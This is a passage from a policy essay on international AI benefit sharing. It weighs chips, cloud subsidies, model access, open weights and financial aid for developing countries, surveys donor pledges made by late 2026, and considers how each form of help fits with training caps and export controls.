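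Aid in the form of computing power is even harder to justify when compared with medicine. GiveWell, an American organisation that evaluates charities, has estimated that the best malaria programmes save a life for roughly $5,000. The eight H100 chips in one server cost $240,000 to $320,000, enough to save about 50 to 60 lives at that rate. A donor whose duty to help is based on need should fund malaria programmes first, unless AI can do as much good for the money.

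Some cheap uses of AI might save as many lives per dollar as malaria programmes, which save one life for every $5,000. The AI system in the Kenyan trial cost $0.04 per patient, so it would match them if it saved one life in 125,000 consultations. The trial was far too small to detect such an effect, and the true effect may be zero. The $0.04 also excludes the clinic's computers and electricity. Still, the possibility justifies a larger trial. Monsoon forecasts are another good candidate for such a use.

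A comparison of costs also has to use the donor's own costs. An AI company whose chips sit idle at night can let schools use them at little cost to itself beyond the electricity, but it has no spare mosquito nets. If the company would not give cash instead, refusing the chips does not protect anyone from malaria. A government that pays full price for the same service, however, could have spent the money on nets.

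The recipients' preferences matter too. Rawls warns donors against paternalism, since the aim of assistance is for a society to run its own affairs. If an elected government would rather have engineers and servers than another clinic, donors should give that choice considerable weight. They have less reason to do so when a ruler wants a data centre for prestige and the people who need the clinic cannot vote him out.

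All of this concerns help that a country can claim because its people are poor. The country that was refused chips lost computing power, and malaria treatment for someone else would not make up for that loss. Cash would let its companies rent chips abroad if the rental services were reliable. If they were not, guaranteed access to computing power would be the better remedy, because the companies could not use cash to buy the chips that the United States refused them.

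AI is the natural form of help for the signing country. It gave up the chance to train strong models while other members kept theirs, and money would not protect it from a state that used those models against it. It could choose cash instead, but the members with the strongest models should not be able to insist on cash to keep the models to themselves.

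## What assistance could consist of: chips, access to models, or money

A country with a claim to help could receive chips, the use of someone else's model, or money. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort proposals by what donors would share: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or financial proceeds. The form of help determines who can later withdraw it, and whether people in the country can only use a model, can also run and adapt one on hardware governed by their own laws, or could even train one.

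### Sharing chips, skills and data

To share computing power, a donor could buy chips for a country, pay part of a developer's cloud bill, or join other donors in running a pool of chips. Dennis and colleagues doubt that governments leading in AI would often buy chips for other governments, because the leaders want to keep control of the chips. Pools and subsidies for developers seem more realistic. A cloud subsidy can cover raw machines, which suit skilled engineers, or ready-made tools that let a small team build an application without managing servers.

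A country that owns its chips can run and adapt models even if the donor loses interest. The donor could still refuse to replace the chips when they wear out, and future chips might contain controls that can be operated remotely. A cloud subsidy lets developers do much the same work, but the donor or the cloud company can end it in a day. Neither the donated chips nor the subsidy is likely to be large enough for frontier training.

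Chips are of little use without engineers and data. In 2022 only about a fifth of AI researchers trained in India had stayed there, according to Dennis and colleagues, so a training programme may mostly supply foreign companies unless it also creates jobs at home. Data may be a better gift. Gulf News' *AI investment boom leaves social impact behind* (2026) cites a finding that leading speech-recognition systems make errors with less than 6% of English but more than 60% of Yoruba, a major language of Nigeria. A good collection of Yoruba recordings would help any developer trying to fix this, and nobody could take it back once people had copied it.

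A company could also publish exactly how it trained its best model. Only developers with very many chips could use the method at full scale, so this would help rich countries that have fallen behind more than it would help Malawi.

### Whether to build data centres at home

*Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, uses a trade model of 85 countries to test whether those with cheap electricity could sell computing power abroad. The model estimates the cost of producing an hour of computing in each country, correcting for electricity subsidies that make some countries look cheaper than they are. It then adds the costs of selling to a foreign buyer, including network delays and a premium for relying on a country whose laws or politics the buyer distrusts.

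Hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost of production and its price is much the same everywhere, so production costs differ by only 12% to 20% between countries. Suppose a country can provide a service for 85 cents that costs a dollar elsewhere. If buyers' distrust has the same effect as a 20% price increase, the service effectively costs them $1.02 and they will buy it elsewhere. Lokshin finds that distrust among buyers in OECD countries removes nearly all of developing countries' potential exports.

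The cost of borrowing has a similar effect. An operator in a developing country whose capital costs ten percentage points more than a large cloud company's in a rich country pays about $0.29 more for each hour that a chip runs. This is roughly an extra 10% a year on $25,000 of equipment, or $2,500, divided by the number of hours in a year. Differences in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producers are only about a quarter as large.

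Investors behave much as the model would predict. Kyrgyzstan is the cheapest potential producer, but has only 5 megawatts of capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. Malaysia, India and Brazil attract far more, although their costs are only average. Exceptions include a $4 billion project in Armenia that will have 50,000 AI chips.

This suggests that donors would help more by guaranteeing loans than by subsidising electricity. The country of 50 million people in the earlier estimate of basic needs would use about 18,400 H100s. Closing a ten-percentage-point gap in borrowing costs would save it about $47 million a year, while moving from the most expensive to the cheapest electricity among the top twenty producers would save about $12 million.

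Lokshin's model is about exports, however, and a health ministry that wants a few servers for its own clinics doesn't have to win the trust of buyers in Germany. The results are therefore a good reason to doubt plans for a new export industry, but a weaker reason to doubt a small national reserve.

Governments can also pay too much to attract a data centre. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* describes tax holidays for foreign cloud companies, including one that lasts until 2047. Excessive tax concessions leave the public with much of the risk while companies take much of the profit, and countries may undercut each other.

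#### The case for adopting existing AI

The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, advises developing countries to adapt small, cheap AI tools to local conditions instead of building large models or big data centres (Nairametrics, *World Bank tells developing economies to stop chasing big AI models*, 2026). The Bank estimates that AI could make workers noticeably more productive in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, not far below the 18.7% in high-income ones.

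The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, from November 2026, reaches a similar conclusion based on public debt. Governments in much of the developing world have little money for AI industrial policies and often measure their full cost badly. They can still adopt AI by governing better and making it easier for businesses to use it.

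Sirimanne and Tesfachew, in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, report that wages and debt payments take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies. In a country with a $20 billion economy, a government that spends a fifth of national output has a budget of $4 billion a year. If wages and debt payments take 80% of that, $800 million is left for everything else. If the country has 20 million people, chips to give everyone ten AI requests a day would cost about a third of the remaining money.

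Governments in low- and middle-income countries buy about $5.4 trillion worth of goods and services a year, according to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*. Officials buying AI often struggle to judge whether a product works, and may become tied to one supplier. A donor could help by paying for independent tests, which would cost far less than a data centre.

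#### The case for hardware under national control

In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly, the UN Secretary-General argues that every country should have a minimum of computing power and data storage so that it can experiment with AI, adapt models to its own needs and keep some autonomy. He adds that officials who have worked with AI can regulate it better and take part in international negotiations. For the poorest countries, he has in mind a small local capacity supplemented by cloud services.

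Some supporters of China's new AI organisation want more than this. Xiong (2026), in *When the South Writes Its Own AI Rules*, an enthusiastic account of the organisation, cites the Chinese scholar Shen Yi, who contrasts giving countries a finished platform to use with jointly building up their abilities. The contrast is fair, but it doesn't show that a data centre is the most valuable thing to build, and a country may gain more from engineers and good medical records.

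Proenca (2026) argues in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* that if AI and robots come to do most of the work, their owners will receive most of the income, so poor countries should help their companies acquire these machines. Proenca assumes this future for the sake of argument and does not predict it. Even in that future, a company in Ghana might earn more from robots that use a rented model than from a building full of chips.

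The arguments for adoption barely weaken the case for a small reserve of chips that keeps important services running. A national data centre with tens of thousands of chips is much harder to justify unless private investors are willing to bear the risk.

### Sharing access to models

Giving people access to an existing model costs far less than helping them train one. Dennis and colleagues note that a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft do, but people in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price, and companies that are losing money may not want to cut prices further. OpenAI nevertheless launched a plan in India for less than $5 a month in August 2025.

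Governments could also subsidise the use of AI, as donors subsidise vaccines for poor countries. These governments would probably favour their own companies. The United States' export bank, for example, lends money to foreign buyers of American AI.

Subsidised access to a company's model lets people use it and sometimes adapt it in limited ways. The company can watch for misuse, but it or its government can cut off access.

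Open-weight models offer more independence, though nobody can withdraw one after its release if it turns out to be dangerous. A donor could pay developers to publish models that handle neglected languages or run on cheap machines. This would be especially useful if the Chinese companies that now publish the best open models stopped doing so.

#### Shared regional computing power

Several countries could share chips that none of them could keep busy alone. In *AI will not scale globally without new capacity infrastructure*, Gill and Dhar use the computing grid for the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory, as their model. The grid links 170 computing centres in 42 countries and serves more than 12,000 scientists. It depends on common rules about who may use the machines and when. Without such rules, a researcher in Accra will benefit little from the 38,000 chips that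 India has promised to offer at subsidised rates.

Gavi's *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution* also calls on low- and middle-income countries to pool their resources. A shared centre could still fail its members if the host government seized it or shut it down during a dispute. If the chips were split evenly among three countries, one government could take away only a third of them. Such a grid suits research better than clinics, where patients often can't wait overnight for a result.

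#### Whether access that can end overnight is enough

Dennis and colleagues warn that a country that has planned around shared AI benefits may be more vulnerable after losing them than it was before it received them. Similarly, if a village sells its ferry because a neighbouring town lets it use a bridge, and the town later closes the bridge, the village is worse off than if it had never had access.

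One could reply that no help lasts for ever. A donor who feeds a hungry family this month has helped it, even with no promise about the next, and a donor who provides an AI service has likewise helped people on every day that it works. But the donor also encouraged them to rely on the service, and so took on a further duty to end it only gradually. The order of June 2026, which made Anthropic withdraw two models, gave hospitals abroad no time to prepare.

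Access that someone else controls can therefore fulfil a duty of assistance if it comes with a substitute and reasonable notice before it ends. A company might promise six months' warning and deposit an older model with a neutral organisation, which would release it to the country's clinics if the service stopped. The company could still switch off a dangerous model at once, because the clinics would have the older one.

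### Sharing money

A country can spend money on whatever it needs most, which may not be AI, but money does not by itself let anyone use, run or train a model. Donors can stop future payments but cannot easily recover money already spent. A corrupt government might keep the money. Donors could instead pay people directly, but would then be deciding how to distribute wealth in someone else's country.

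#### Profit-sharing

Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, an AI company would promise to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous. If it promised half of any profits above 1% of world output, it would owe nothing until it earned more than $1 trillion a year, which no company has ever done. Such a promise costs the company little now and could be worth a great deal later, but it doesn't help poor countries today.

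A company's promise to share its profits could also be hard to keep. Shareholders might object, so Dennis and colleagues think a legally binding promise made early would be more reliable. OpenAI's history supports this view. The company began with a limit on its investors' returns, with anything above it going to its nonprofit parent, but dropped the limit when it reorganised in October 2025.

A public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. It would have the most money to give when AI companies were doing well, which may also be when AI was putting the most people out of work. The fund would lose money if the companies failed.

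#### Taxes on AI use

A government could fund foreign aid by taxing AI companies' profits or by taxing the use of AI. A tax on use is harder to avoid by moving profits abroad, because the government where the customer lives can collect it. If customers around the world spent $200 billion a year on AI services, a 1% tax would raise $2 billion.

The design of a tax on AI services matters a lot to poor users. The AI system in the Kenyan clinics cost $0.04 per patient. A flat charge of one cent per consultation would raise that cost by a quarter, while a 1% tax would add only 0.04 cents. The tax could also exempt customers in poor countries. Kenya could instead tax foreign AI services itself and keep the revenue, but this would not be assistance, because its own people would pay most of the tax. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax American digital companies.

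The UN Secretary-General proposes a voluntary version, in which large technology companies would donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion at those rates would require transactions worth between $6 trillion and $30 trillion. A precedent is the charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health organisation Unitaid since 2006. That is about $130 million a year, far short of $3 billion. A tax would be more dependable than donations because companies could not choose to stop paying.

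#### A global fund

The Secretary-General would put such donations into a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. The fund would focus on countries with hardly any computing power, data or trained people, and aim to bring a group of them to a basic level within two to four years, with a national AI centre, some servers, trained staff and the ability to adapt existing models. Split equally among 50 countries, $3 billion would give each $60 million, which is enough for a national centre but only about a quarter of the cost of the chips needed to give 20 million people ten requests a day.

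The fund could make its grants depend on results, as the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria does. This discourages waste, but a country with few officials may miss its targets because it lacks the skills the grant was meant to provide.

Donors could also make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years, sell bonds to investors to raise money they can spend at once, and repay the investors as the pledged money comes in. Vaccine bonds nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, which buys vaccines for poor countries, in its first five years. The Secretary-General suggests using AI bonds for data centres. That makes sense for buildings and power lines, but donors would still be paying for chips long after the chips had become obsolete.

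Development banks are another possible source. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* proposes that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund make AI infrastructure as central to their financing as ports and roads once were. Most of this financing would presumably be loans. A country already struggling with its debts would have to be confident that the chips would earn enough to repay the loans within a few years.

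### What donors had promised by late 2026

A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. UN News (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, which is less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. Five months later, he was still promising to present recommendations for the fund soon, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a UN network to share expertise.

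The Gates Foundation has made the largest recent promise by a charity, according to *Бил Гейтс дава 1 млрд. долара*, a report in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. It has promised to spend about $400 million each on AI for education and for health, and about $100 million each on farming and on data in neglected languages. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) and AI Central's *China Plants The Flag* (2026) cover China's offers.

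| Donor and year | Sum or other offer | Recipients | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export bank, 2020 to 2023 | Nearly $8 million in finance | Foreign buyers of American AI | Dennis and colleagues |
| Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners, 2023 | $100 million | AI projects for development in Africa | Dennis and colleagues |
| US-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, 2024 | $100 million | Developing countries | Dennis and colleagues |
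| Global AI Summit on Africa, 2025 | A $60 billion fund | African countries | United Nations |
| China, 2026 | 5,000 training places over five years | Developing countries | China Economic Review |
| China, 2026 | A weather-prediction system, over five years | 30 countries | AI Central |
| Gates Foundation, 2026 | $1 billion over two years | Health, education, farming and language projects | 24 Chasa |
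| OpenAI and the Gates Foundation | $50 million | Health workers in Rwandan clinics | 24 Chasa |

Apart from the export bank's finance, these are promises, and it is much harder to find out how much money has arrived. The Secretary-General's 2025 report notes that several recent announcements left the source of the money unclear. Even if the African fund reached every country on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might receive nothing. *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), a white paper from Oxford, warns that poor coordination could worsen inequality instead of building lasting abilities in poorer countries.

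The sums are also small compared with commercial spending. The Gates Foundation's $500 million a year is about 1% of what OpenAI had committed to spend on computing power in 2026. Some organisations have made promises without naming a sum. In September 2026, 60 organisations set a five-year goal of making AI work in the languages of 3.4 billion people whom it now serves badly (WAM's *Global organisations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026)). Each is to contribute its own resources.

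American policy has moved from aid towards trade. In 2025 the Trump administration closed the main US aid agency and, in July, ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to applications. The programme may help countries that can pay, such as Brazil or Indonesia, more than poorer ones such as Malawi.

China's 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year, or about eight for each of some 130 developing countries. China will also open cooperation centres with regional organisations, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The weather system may be its most useful offer, because there is better evidence for forecasts than for most other uses of AI in poor countries. But recipients would still depend on China if they could not run the system themselves.

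### Five objections to benefit sharing

Dennis and colleagues consider five objections to benefit sharing, which apply to all three forms. One is that sharing may be redundant. AI already spreads quickly through the market, prices are falling, and people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open Llama models. But heavy use can still be expensive. In early 2025, two million tokens from a leading model, roughly twice what someone making ten requests a day would use in a month, cost about $18, or 17% of average monthly output per person in Ethiopia. Falling prices will probably solve much of this problem, but they won't help the third of the world's people who have no reliable internet connection. The objection is therefore stronger against subsidising subscriptions than against paying for power lines and phone masts.

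Benefit sharing may also be intractable, because donors would have to act against their own interests. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Sharing one resource may achieve little if others are missing. Nobody has settled whether to divide money equally among countries or according to population or need. Dennis and colleagues would begin with cheap, uncontroversial projects, such as internet connections and applications for health or farming. Donors' past failures are a good reason to ask for binding pledges, but they don't excuse a state from providing the assistance it owes.

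A more worrying objection is that sharing could increase the risks from AI, because more people could misuse strong systems and more developers might compete to build them. Suppose a country could spend $10 billion for a 10% chance of creating an industry worth $50 billion. It would expect to lose $5 billion, so it would stay out. If other countries shared technology that raised its chance to 30%, it would expect to gain $5 billion and might join the race. Promising it more than $5 billion could persuade it to stay out. Sharing money can therefore reduce competition where sharing technology would increase it. Audits and checks on how people use shared chips would address some of the danger of misuse.

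Leading states may also refuse to share what is most valuable. The *World Development Report 2026* describes each layer of the AI industry, from minerals to chips, as a possible choke point, and both the United States and China have used their positions to restrict exports. The World Bank expects this rivalry to affect whether and how developing countries can get AI. States could share systems without the abilities that matter most to their security, but those abilities may be hard to remove, and the systems may be less useful without them. Rivalry can also lead states to offer assistance. Financial Express' *What is WAICO?* reports that analysts see China's programmes as a way to win influence from the United States.

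The last objection is that a donor could use its help to coerce the recipient. It might restrict the trade in chips and then present an exception as a gift, or wait until a country's public services depended on its models and then threaten to withdraw the models unless the country changed its policies. Dennis and colleagues want recipients to help design the arrangements, and think donors will need to accept some way of being held to their commitments. This objection is strong against help that a donor can end at will, but weak against money already paid or a model already downloaded.

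### Which forms fit with a limit

A government that limits AI for safety could undermine those limits by giving away what it restricts. The table below compares the forms of help under a training cap and under an export control.

| Form of help | What it lets a country do | Who can withdraw it | With a training cap | With an export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chips | Run and adapt models | Nobody, though replacements may not come | Fits if the number is small or inspectors can visit | Needs a licence or an exception |
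| Cloud subsidy or regional pool | Run and adapt models while it lasts | The donor, the operator or the host government | Fits if the operator checks large jobs | Fits if the operator checks its customers |
| Use over the internet | Use a model | The company or its government | Fits | Fits unless the control covers the service |
| Open-weight model | Use, run and adapt it | Nobody | Fits if the model is safe to release | Fits unless the control covers the model |
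| Frontier training methods | Train, if it has enough chips | Nobody | Works against the cap | Works against the control |
| Money | Whatever it can buy | The donor, for future payments | Fits | Fits, but cannot buy what the control forbids |

Access over the internet is the easiest form of assistance to combine with a training cap. The leading states could keep the files of a large model and let people elsewhere use it under safeguards, an arrangement known as structured access. They would have to watch for customers who collect millions of answers to train their own model.

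Sharing computing power needs more supervision. Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies classify their customers' work to make sure nobody is training a high-risk model on shared chips. They could do this without reading a clinic's records, because a large training run keeps many linked chips busy for days or weeks, while a clinic sends short requests. Some researchers object that outside monitoring undermines the independence that shared chips were supposed to bring. The objection has some force, but a country would have less reason to object if chips in California were subject to the same checks.

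Inspectors cannot track training methods as they can track chips. Sharing more efficient methods would weaken a cap set in FLOP, because developers could train more capable models without exceeding it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research into such methods for this reason. Teaching people to adapt a model to Yoruba or check its medical advice carries little of this risk, so donors can still teach the skills that poor countries need most.

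Export controls can hinder even harmless help. Suppose donors built a regional centre in Kenya for clinics and universities in East and Central Africa. Its suppliers would need an American licence once it passed the limit of about 758 H100s for companies from embargoed countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Unless the United States gave the centre a standing approval, donors would pay for chips that some of the poorest people in the region could hardly use.
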